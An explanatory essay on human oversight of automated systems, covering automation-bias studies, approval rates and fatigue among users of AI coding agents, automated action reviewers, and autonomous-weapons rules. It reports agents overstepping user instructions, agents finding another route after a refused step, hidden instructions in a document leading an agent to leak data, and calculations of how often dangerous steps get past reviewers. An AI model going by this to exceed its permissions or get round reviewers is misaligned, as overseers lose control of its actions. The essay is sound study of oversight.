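Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, from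 a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

This is evidence against the fear that military users will simply defer to the machine. Cadets also changed their answers less often overall than the public did. Kahn and colleagues report two sets of figures for this, 14% against 23% in their tables and 6.5% against 11.6% in their text, but in both the cadets switched a little over half as often.

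The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is a sensible way to use the information. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier who exaggerated a product's testing could have influenced the cadets more easily than the public.

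It isn't clear that West Point's training explains the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and a larger share of them were men. Fewer than half of those invited completed it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%, and people who can do a task themselves need less advice. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

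### Distrust of good advice

People can also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. They reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues count this in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't make them better at accepting good advice.

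Those figures are probably too high. If 702 people each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round came with AI advice, there should be about 1,560 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues analyse 1,592, which is close to that total, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants whose correct answer the AI confirmed had no reason to switch, but would apparently count as having rejected good advice. The finding about bad advice is more reliable. Cadets were probably right more often to begin with, so they had more chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice, yet they did so less often.

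How much harm distrust does depends on what the machine recommends. If it recommends an attack and the reviewer wrongly refuses, the attack doesn't happen. If it correctly identifies an aircraft as civilian and the crew don't believe it, they may shoot down an airliner. Kahn and colleagues describe the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988 this way. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely.

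When reviewers only decide whether an attack goes ahead, trusting the machine too little usually does less harm than trusting it too much. But if they keep refusing good requests, the people waiting for approval will want to get rid of the review.

### From a survey to a real attack

The cadets were not under fire and lost nothing if they misidentified an aircraft, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. High workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, and all three are common in battle. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. Kahn thinks armies may manage automation bias better than businesses because they control their own training and equipment testing, but she warns that having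 a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security".

Participants in the aircraft test probably found it easier to resist bad advice because they gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer once they have given it. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for a computer's wrong one in only 6% of cases. Skitka's students, who had no answer of their own when the recommendation appeared, followed 65% of the wrong recommendations. The tasks differ too much to prove that the order mattered. But an approval gate usually shows the machine's proposal first, as Skitka's simulator did. For example, a programmer approves commands that a coding agent has already written.

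The cadets also had little chance to get used to a reliable machine. They received ten rounds of advice that was wrong about half the time, whereas a targeting system might be right for months before it makes a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Their test also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A low rate of deference in a twelve-minute survey is therefore weak evidence of how often an officer would defer to a good system in the sixth month of using it.

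Someone approving an agent's next step inside a stranger's network often sees only what the agent reports about computers they have never used, a difficulty that none of these experiments had. Skitka's students could look at gauges that were always right, and in the easier rounds the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves. If the agent's report is wrong, paying closer attention to it won't help. An authorised tester, unlike an intruder, can at least phone the client to ask what a server does before letting the agent touch it.

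## What happens when people approve an AI agent's actions one by one?

AI coding agents write, run and fix software on a programmer's own computer, and the programmer answers their requests for permission many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read the project's files without approval. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, it stops before most actions that would edit a file, connect to the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The programmer sees the proposed command and allows or refuses it. They can also choose to allow later commands of that kind without being prompted.

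The best-measured case of step-by-step approval comes from ordinary use of AI agents rather than attacks, because the companies that make the agents can count users' answers across huge numbers of sessions. These users are also in a fairly good position to review commands. Most can read them, and a bad command could destroy their own work, whereas someone approving steps inside a stranger's network has less to lose. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, asking for permission was workable only because the average user is a developer.

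### What approval rates can and can't show

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests in March 2026 (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% by August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic thinks many of them have approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve after seeing many requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI company Perplexity has named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

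A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 720 of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have needed a person's permission. An AI model reviewed those 720 instead and refused seven, or about 1%. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests, so they may be stricter than the AI model, although the two products don't require permission for the same actions.

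People also refuse requests for reasons other than danger. In a survey of 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), about 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

The ways people avoid the requests are better evidence of inattention. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files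 contributed to 31.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do so, at 61%. Those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%). People who use agents more might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

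Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests, and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore be weak evidence of how much somebody trusts the agent.

### A test with dangerous commands

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

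The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

These results look bad for human review, but the setting may exaggerate the problem. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people who know they are in a test environment may reasonably assume that a destructive command can't hurt anything. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic doesn't list the commands or define "clearly dangerous". It describes the participants as professional testers, but as developers in the caption of its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces in a blog post.

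The drop from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make the automated reviewer the default. In auto mode, a second AI model checks risky kinds of action in the user's place. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August 2026 and is now the usual starting mode on all of them. Users in this mode no longer approve most individual steps, though they can still watch and interrupt.

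The automated reviewer makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. In the blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm. But he points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

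Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work.

Adding a person to the automated reviewer would hardly have helped in the experiment. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the model let through, so the combination would have caught 89.6% instead of the model's 89.0%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they should have stopped about 16. The commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people too.

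### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

People do much better when the requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who approved every action separately blocked 60% of these seven actions. Only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport, while 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

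In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested harm caused by steps that each look harmless. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file contains the raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private.

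Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw an ordinary permission request caught 45% of the requests that broke the instructions. Those who saw the original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions caught 68%. A screen that also explained the combined effect of the steps raised this to 76%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

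The extra information took time to read. The median decision took 33 seconds when the screen showed the combined effect, compared with 16 seconds for an ordinary request, so a reviewer could review only about half as many actions in the same time. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

Bad requests made up half of what Hossain and colleagues' participants saw and 39% of what Yan's participants saw, while Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request in a session. The experiments also used different kinds of harm, so the share of bad requests can't explain the whole difference in results. But an agent attacking a network would probably send its operator requests more like those in Anthropic's test, with many technical commands and few that stand out.

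### The odds of getting ten dangerous steps approved

A harmful operation often takes many steps, which gives even a poor reviewer several chances to stop it. If the reviewer catches a share c of dangerous steps, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance that n dangerous steps all pass is

(1 − c)ⁿ

At Anthropic's catch rate of 13.6%, the probability that a reviewer approves all of ten dangerous steps is 0.864¹⁰, or about 23%. The reviewer would therefore refuse at least one step about 77% of the time. This calculation counts only steps that a reviewer could recognise as dangerous, so a chain of harmless-looking steps would be more likely to get through.

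Fatigue weakens this protection. If the catch rate falls to 5%, all ten steps pass about 60% of the time. Fatigue also makes one miss more likely to follow another, because someone who approves a request without reading it will probably do the same with the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day and can read each one with a reviewer who gets 500 and is approving out of habit by the 300th.

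In the extreme case, 13.6% of reviewers would refuse every dangerous command and the rest would refuse none. The average catch rate would be the same, but all ten steps would pass about 86% of the time. We can't tell from Anthropic's experiment how close people are to this extreme, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. At that catch rate, the real chance that all ten steps pass is probably between 23% and 86%.

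Refusing one action also doesn't always end the task. When OpenAI's automated reviewer refuses an action, Codex finds an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases, according to Trębacz and colleagues. This is useful if the goal is legitimate and the new method is safer, but if the goal is harmful, the new method may cause the same harm.

Suppose the agent can retry each refused step once, and the reviewer is no more alert the second time. A step then fails only if the reviewer refuses it twice, which happens 0.136 × 0.136 = 1.8% of the time. All ten dangerous steps get through about 83% of the time, compared with 23% without retries. A reviewer who has just refused something may well look harder at the next request, which would lower the 83% figure.

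Ending the whole task at the first refusal would prevent this, but it would also end a lot of ordinary work. If users refused 3% of requests, a task that needed 50 approvals would finish only about 22% of the time. Claude Code uses a looser rule in auto mode, where it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage lasts longer than one tiring session. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have their own work to finish while supervising an agent that produces more than they can read, so they start to rely on shortcuts. They also get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned factory operators would.

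AI agents add a danger that the factories Bainbridge described didn't have. Companies often train AI models on people's reactions to them. If a tired user's approval counts as a success, later models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less careful.

This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues suggest only that it could happen, and don't show that it has. Much of their evidence for lasting decline comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The rise in Claude Code's approval rate from 93% to 97% fits their argument, but the rate would also rise if the agent had learned to make fewer bad requests.

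Anthropic's usage data also suggest that some people adapt. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which works only if they notice when it goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will learn to handle agents as they learned to handle search engines by arguing that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions.

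Their remedies include:

- asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation
- reserving requests for decisions that need human judgement, and grouping related actions together
- planting known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them
- requiring breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having them practise the work without AI
- giving the approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it

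Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these measures together on people who oversee agents. Skitka's "Verify" label had no effect, which is a reason to doubt that more reminders will help. Planted errors are more promising because an organisation could at least use them to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge people's performance.

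A programmer who approves a coding agent's command usually wants the task finished, and refusing the command delays it. Separating the roles addresses this problem, while rest and training don't.

### Reviewing the plan instead of each step

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything. The user can approve the plan and let auto mode handle the rest, approve it but check each edit, or send it back. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. The higher rate suggests that people read plans before they answer, but it doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans, because users also reject plans to ask for a different design.

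Reviewing an agent's plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the reviewer sees the steps together. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that people judge an action better when they can see how it fits with earlier ones. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) did much of their supervision during planning so they would have less to do later.

The danger of approving a plan is that the agent may not follow it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers trust the plan to match what the agent does, and check it instead of the code. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the agent goes wrong only after it reads a document with hidden instructions, so even a perfect review of the plan would have missed the problem. Each approval can also lead to more harm when it covers a whole plan, if nobody reviews the steps that follow.

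Checks during the task could reduce this risk. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred checking this way. This suggests that well-placed checks don't have to slow the work down, but the experiment didn't measure whether people stopped dangerous actions.

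Fewer requests don't necessarily make people more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow an action, forbid it or have the assistant ask them first, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. They received fewer requests than the people who approved each action separately, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those people. Perhaps having a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

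It is probably best for a person to approve a plan, then decide again if the agent departs from it or is about to do something irreversible. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted a similar check before the agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Even in the article announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

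### When the approver wants the harmful result

All these experiments measured whether people notice harm they are supposed to refuse. Someone who wants the harm will approve ten dangerous steps as readily as one, however alert they are. Breaks, training and clearer summaries would only help them spot commands that might spoil the attack, making it more likely to succeed.

Automated reviewers don't solve the problem either, because they base their decisions on what the user appears to want. OpenAI's reviewer approves some risky actions if the user explicitly requests them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can clear many blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For the remaining blocks, the user can leave auto mode and approve the command themselves. Anthropic explains that a check based on the user's intent detects nothing unusual when the user gives the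 harmful instruction. The same is true if somebody has tricked an honest user into giving it.

Separating the roles is the only one of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies that would still offer much protection, because it gives the decision to someone other than the person who wants the harm.

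## What do the rules on autonomous weapons and cyber operations require of a human?

To some extent, armies already separate the role of approving a weapon from the role of using it. Officials decide whether the army should own a missile, and a soldier who had no part in that decision later launches it without them there. The main US rule on such decisions for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

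The 2023 text of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop," though officials sometimes describe it as a human-in-the-loop rule. In June 2026, for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cited the directive as maintaining that a person has "always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous systems. The directive contains no such statement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

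### Judgment without approval of each strike

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or specify when anyone must exercise that judgment. Officials who review a new weapon check that people can use their judgment in the "planning and employment processes", so a decision made well before the attack can count.

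Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy any missile launcher it finds in a certain valley during the next two hours. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but the commander has judged what the drone may attack, where, and for how long. The Pentagon could consider this an appropriate level of judgment for that weapon.

The directive classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. Operator-supervised weapons are formally a type of autonomous weapon, but the table lists them separately because the directive treats them differently.

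| Class | What the operator does | Can it attack targets the operator hasn't selected? | Does it need approval from three senior officials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets | Not by design | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop it | Yes | Not for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous weapons | Activates it | Yes | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

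Semi-autonomous weapons are the closest to having a human in the loop, but their software may still find and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, and choose when to fire. The operator may also select a specific group instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, which is why the drone in the valley would be autonomous. One selection can therefore allow the destruction of a whole flotilla, though the size of the flotilla at least limits the harm per approval.

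That limit is less firm for "fire and forget" missiles, which find their targets on their own after launch. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that "maximize the probability" that the missile's seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. If the operator selects a warship and a ferry sails into the area after launch, the missile may still hit the ferry.

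The operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This arrangement is called having a human on the loop. Under this definition, some damage may occur before anyone steps in, and how much depends on how fast the weapon works and how quickly its crew notices a mistake.

### Limits on time, area and failure

The directive comes closest to setting an upper limit on harm where it restricts how long and where a weapon can attack. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. This restriction reduces the damage that one decision to launch can cause, even if nobody is watching the weapon.

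But the directive doesn't set a maximum time or area. A commander could intend the drone to hunt for two hours in one valley or for a week across a province, and both would satisfy the rule if the weapon kept to the plan. Testing has to provide only "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will do so. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking.

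These provisions address unintended harm. An "unintended engagement" is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage. For harm that commanders intend, the directive mostly refers to other rules, such as the law of war and the military's own rules of engagement.

Much of the directive is about engineering and training. Weapons must go through realistic tests, including against opponents who try to fool them. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show what state the system is in, and make clear how to switch its functions on and off. The armed services must teach operators and commanders what the weapon can't do, and test it further if its software changes. Some of these requirements address problems that psychologists have found, such as operators losing track of what a machine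 is doing. But the directive doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many wrong targets an operator would refuse, which is the most useful figure for deciding whether an approval gate works.

### Who must approve the weapon itself

The directive's strictest approval step applies to new weapons rather than strikes. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the military can use it, the three must approve it again, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. They check the design, the test results, the training and a legal review.

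This is a real approval gate, because nothing goes ahead until all three agree, and they have more time and information than a soldier looking at a screen. But they approve a kind of weapon. Once they have approved a drone, the directive doesn't limit how many the military can buy or how often it can launch them. In the earlier formula, there are only two approvals, but there is no set limit on the harm that can follow from them.

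A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This matters for AI because a software update can change how a weapon behaves without changing anything a soldier can see. The rule still depends on someone noticing that a change is big enough to require a review.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

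- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or very large attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

The supervised weapons on this list may select only equipment, such as incoming missiles, not people. Exempting them makes sense because a crew under missile attack may not have time to approve each shot, and the targets are usually dangerous objects with nobody inside. These weapons must still meet the requirements on testing and human judgment. Commanders also can't put them to other uses without approval, so a ship's crew can't simply set a gun cleared for shooting down missiles to select people on shore.

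The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about a waiver within 30 days and explain why it was issued, which weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. That makes a waiver harder to hide, but Congress may not hear of it until the weapon is already in use. The public learns even less. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. Outsiders don't know how many weapons the three officials have refused, so they can't tell whether the review stops bad weapons or mostly delays good ones.

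Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, and criticised it for keeping the basic structure of the 2012 version. The directive is inadequate if the aim is to have a person decide on each killing. It does more for the narrower aim of stopping the US military from using autonomous weapons that don't do what their commanders expect.

### The order to rewrite the directive

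On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. In early December it was unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon had issued a new version, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version would contain. It calls for the military to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and commanders to remain accountable for how they use them. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a human on the loop. Its public text doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, and it has a classified annex.

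NSPM-11 would also remove AI companies as possible approvers of attacks. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from endangering soldiers by switching off a system in the middle of a war, but it is also meant to prevent an AI company from stopping an attack that the US military wants.

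Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to ask how a quick rewrite would protect troops and civilians. One of his concerns is that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into hitting American soldiers or local civilians, hoping that the host country would then close its bases to the United States. Rigorous testing against such tricks would help more than requiring an operator's approval, because the operator might see the same false picture as the weapon. Gallego also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war, a concern that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

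Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and later ran the aircraft-recognition survey with Kahn, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and saw more need for Congress to protect the human role by law. His trust makes sense for malfunctions, since no army wants a weapon that hits its own side, but an army has less self-interest in limiting harm to foreign civilians.

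The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June, would turn the senior review into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require that operators can supervise a system and intervene, that they get enough data to monitor it, and that the system records how it selected its targets. These rules would come close to requiring a human on the loop, whereas the current directive lets the three officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises.

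These requirements cover what operators must be able to see and do, but not which decisions they must make themselves, except for nuclear weapons. The draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from choosing the targets, so a president could still be deciding whether to strike targets that AI had chosen.

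The draft depends heavily on testing, but the Pentagon's testing office may not be able to do it well. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new weapons.

It is also unclear whether these rules cover software that recommends targets but doesn't fire at them. The directive covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. This seems right for judging human control, because an officer who approves a hundred recommended targets depends on that software far more than on the system that drops the bombs.

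### A change in targeting doctrine

Bloomberg revealed on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance staffs use to choose and approve targets. The military approved the new doctrine in April and has not released it, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni.

Accounts of the change differ. SoftwareSeni claims that the doctrine moves people from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts, with perhaps seconds to veto them. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state news agency, gives a milder version. It says the doctrine describes a possible future move to systems in which AI starts actions under human control, but stresses that humans start them under current rules. According to the report, fast-moving wars and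 rivals' progress might later require fully autonomous systems.

Neither outlet is an ideal source, but the milder version is more believable. It separates current rules from future plans, and a Russian state outlet would have little reason to make the Pentagon look more cautious than it is. If it is accurate, the doctrine still leaves the decision to a human, but planners are supposed to prepare for removing that step.

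### What "meaningful human control" means

Campaigners and many governments want a stricter standard than appropriate judgment. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted humans to have this control over individual attacks. It later said this would require predictable technology, a user with accurate information about the weapon and where it will be used, a chance to act in time, and someone accountable. An officer who presses "approve" without knowing what is at the target would not have meaningful control, despite being in the loop.

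The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands its abilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

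Suppose the drone finds a missile launcher parked beside a school. If its commander would not want to attack there, tracking requires the drone not to fire. Tracing requires that someone, perhaps the commander or a designer, knew how well the drone could recognise a school and accepted responsibility for using the drone.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, so a weapon with no approval step could in principle meet both. A system with an approval step could still fail both if a tired reviewer approves everything. Tracking is very demanding in practice, because the drone would have to recognise every fact that would change a decent commander's mind, including ones nobody thought to test. An approval step is one way to make up for facts the drone misses, but only if the person approving can see the school.

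The United States has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" and instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, it argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that a person can exercise judgment over the use of force without controlling the weapon manually. A guided missile may follow its commander's intention more accurately than a gun aimed by hand, although the person has less control over its flight. This is a fair objection to measuring control by how much a person does. But "appropriate" is so flexible that anyone outside the Pentagon will find it hard to show that a weapon falls short of the standard.

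Negotiators have tried to combine "judgement" and "control" in one phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, mentions "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CAHJC). One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that allows for neither CAHJC nor meaningful human control. The compromise includes the terms each side prefers, but it doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate in a given context.

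### What states agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to work on possible elements of an agreement. Its instructions, quoted in a United Nations transcript, were to do so "without prejudging its nature", meaning the agreement might or might not be legally binding. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 states had agreed on the group's text in September 2026.

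States then met in November to decide whether to turn this work into a treaty. More than 100 of them wanted new law, and seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The attempt to get a mandate for a binding treaty collapsed on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to the Guardian's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the United States was also reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

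The conference instead gave states two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on these weapons. The instrument may carry no legal obligations. The chair said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law should prohibit and which it should only regulate, according to Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026).

For now, the decision doesn't change what any soldier has to do. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for a binding treaty, regretted that the conference failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots objected that states had set no clear path to binding rules. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch was disappointed by the lack of urgency while the technology was advancing so fast. A more hopeful reading is that countries that dislike binding rules have at least agreed to write something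 down. But decisions still need consensus, and Bot Mutiny notes that the convention hasn't produced a new law on weapons in 30 years.

Even the treaty that the Red Cross wants would not require a person to approve every strike. The Red Cross seeks to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), it and the UN want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that target people. Both bans would limit harm more directly than an approval rule. A ban on weapons that target people, for instance, would protect people from being targeted even if an operator were careless or inattentive, though not from being hit by mistake.

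### What the rules require for hacking

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so it does not require the Pentagon to put a hacking agent or a worm through senior review, limit the time and area in which it operates, or design it to allow for human judgment. CSIS noted that the 2012 version had the same exemption.

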